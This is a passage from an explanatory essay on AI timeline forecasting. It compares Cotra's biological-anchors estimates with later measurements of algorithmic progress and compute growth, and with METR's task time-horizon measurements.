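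Alexander thinks she adjusted in the wrong direction. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks and hard ones.

The same difficulty arises in chess. Christiano compared the program that won the 1995 computer championship with a modern one. The modern program could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, but the old program could hardly have reached the level of 2015 on any amount of hardware. Software progress therefore looks much greater when measured against the 2015 standard than against the 1995 one.

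Recent estimates for language models also vary. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the computation needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements on small models and could account for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. Much of the larger gain others found came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. Cotra's rate was therefore close for small models but much too low for the largest ones.

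A rough calculation shows how much the choice matters. GPT-3 took about 3×10^23 FLOP to train, so effective compute has to grow by a factor of 10^11 to reach the medium-horizon anchor. If growth is constant, the number of years is

11 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth in computation × yearly algorithmic progress)

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Times per year | Years from 2020, computation growing 2.8 times a year | Years from 2020, computation growing 3.6 times a year |
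|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 1.3 | 20 | 16 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5 | 18 | 15 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 | 16 | 14 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 | 12 | 11 |
| Epoch's figure, as used by Crox | 3.0 | 12 | 11 |

Correcting only the algorithms moves the date eight years earlier, and correcting only the computation moves it four years earlier. But even Cotra's original rates reach the anchor in 2040 if they stay constant. Her median was later because she expected growth to slow and gave weight to higher anchors. How reasonable the early 2030s is as a date therefore depends heavily on computation continuing to grow 3.6 times a year, though spending can't outgrow the economy indefinitely.

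### Whether the anchors passed the test

Alexander finds the history of Cotra's report encouraging. She correctly expected progress to be fairly smooth and to come from more computation. No new method has displaced neural networks, though Yudkowsky thought one might. Correcting one or two of the report's inputs gives a date that many people now find plausible.

That tests her growth model more than her brain figures. Alexander says the choice of anchor hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest ones cancel out and the forecast barely changes if only the medium one remains. Faster growth makes the choice matter even less. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, it passes Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor (one childhood) around 2024 and her median for the evolution anchor (the whole history of animal life) around 2037. Because these dates are only 13 years apart, the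 method can't reveal much about which anchor is right.

The corrected date, 2030, has not come true either. There is no consensus that human-level AI exists, so 2030 can only be compared with current opinion, some of which comes from models of this kind. Kokotajlo, for example, recalls adjusting the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet to his own views and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked why he didn't admit that the intuition came first, since the same method could produce 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure which came first.

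The lowest anchor, based on a human lifetime, has been roughly tested. At Epoch's growth rates, effective compute reached about 4×10^29 FLOP by 2026, more than a million times the compute used to train GPT-3. That is well above Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor and hundreds of thousands of times the simple lifetime figure of 10^24. If either lifetime figure were enough with 2020 methods, developers should have had human-level AI by now. This test assumes that effective compute means the same thing at every scale, which the work on small models gives some reason to doubt. The higher anchors remain untested because effective compute has not yet reached them.

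### What forecasters use now

Epoch AI's GATE model still uses an estimate of the brain's computation for the hardest tasks, but many forecasters now start with measurements of what AI systems can do. The best-known measure comes from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR gives systems tasks, mostly in software, for which it knows how long a skilled person takes. It then finds the task length, in human time, at which a system has a 50% success rate.

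This replaces Cotra's hypothetical horizon with something observable. Alexander notes that systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds and were approaching tasks that take a day. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest systems had reached about that level.

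*AI Futures Model* guesses that AI could seriously speed up its own development once it can handle tasks that take between a few weeks and a few months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, going from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a month of full-time work, or about 170 hours, would take 14 or 15 months (3.4 doublings).

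Forecasts based on time horizons do not require an estimate of how many FLOP/s are equivalent to one synapse. Their threshold is also uncertain, however, because a system that completes half of a set of month-long programming tests may still be unable to do a month of an ordinary job, where instructions are vague and nobody scores the result. Alexander warns that the horizon needed in practice may correspond to a very different number on METR's graph.
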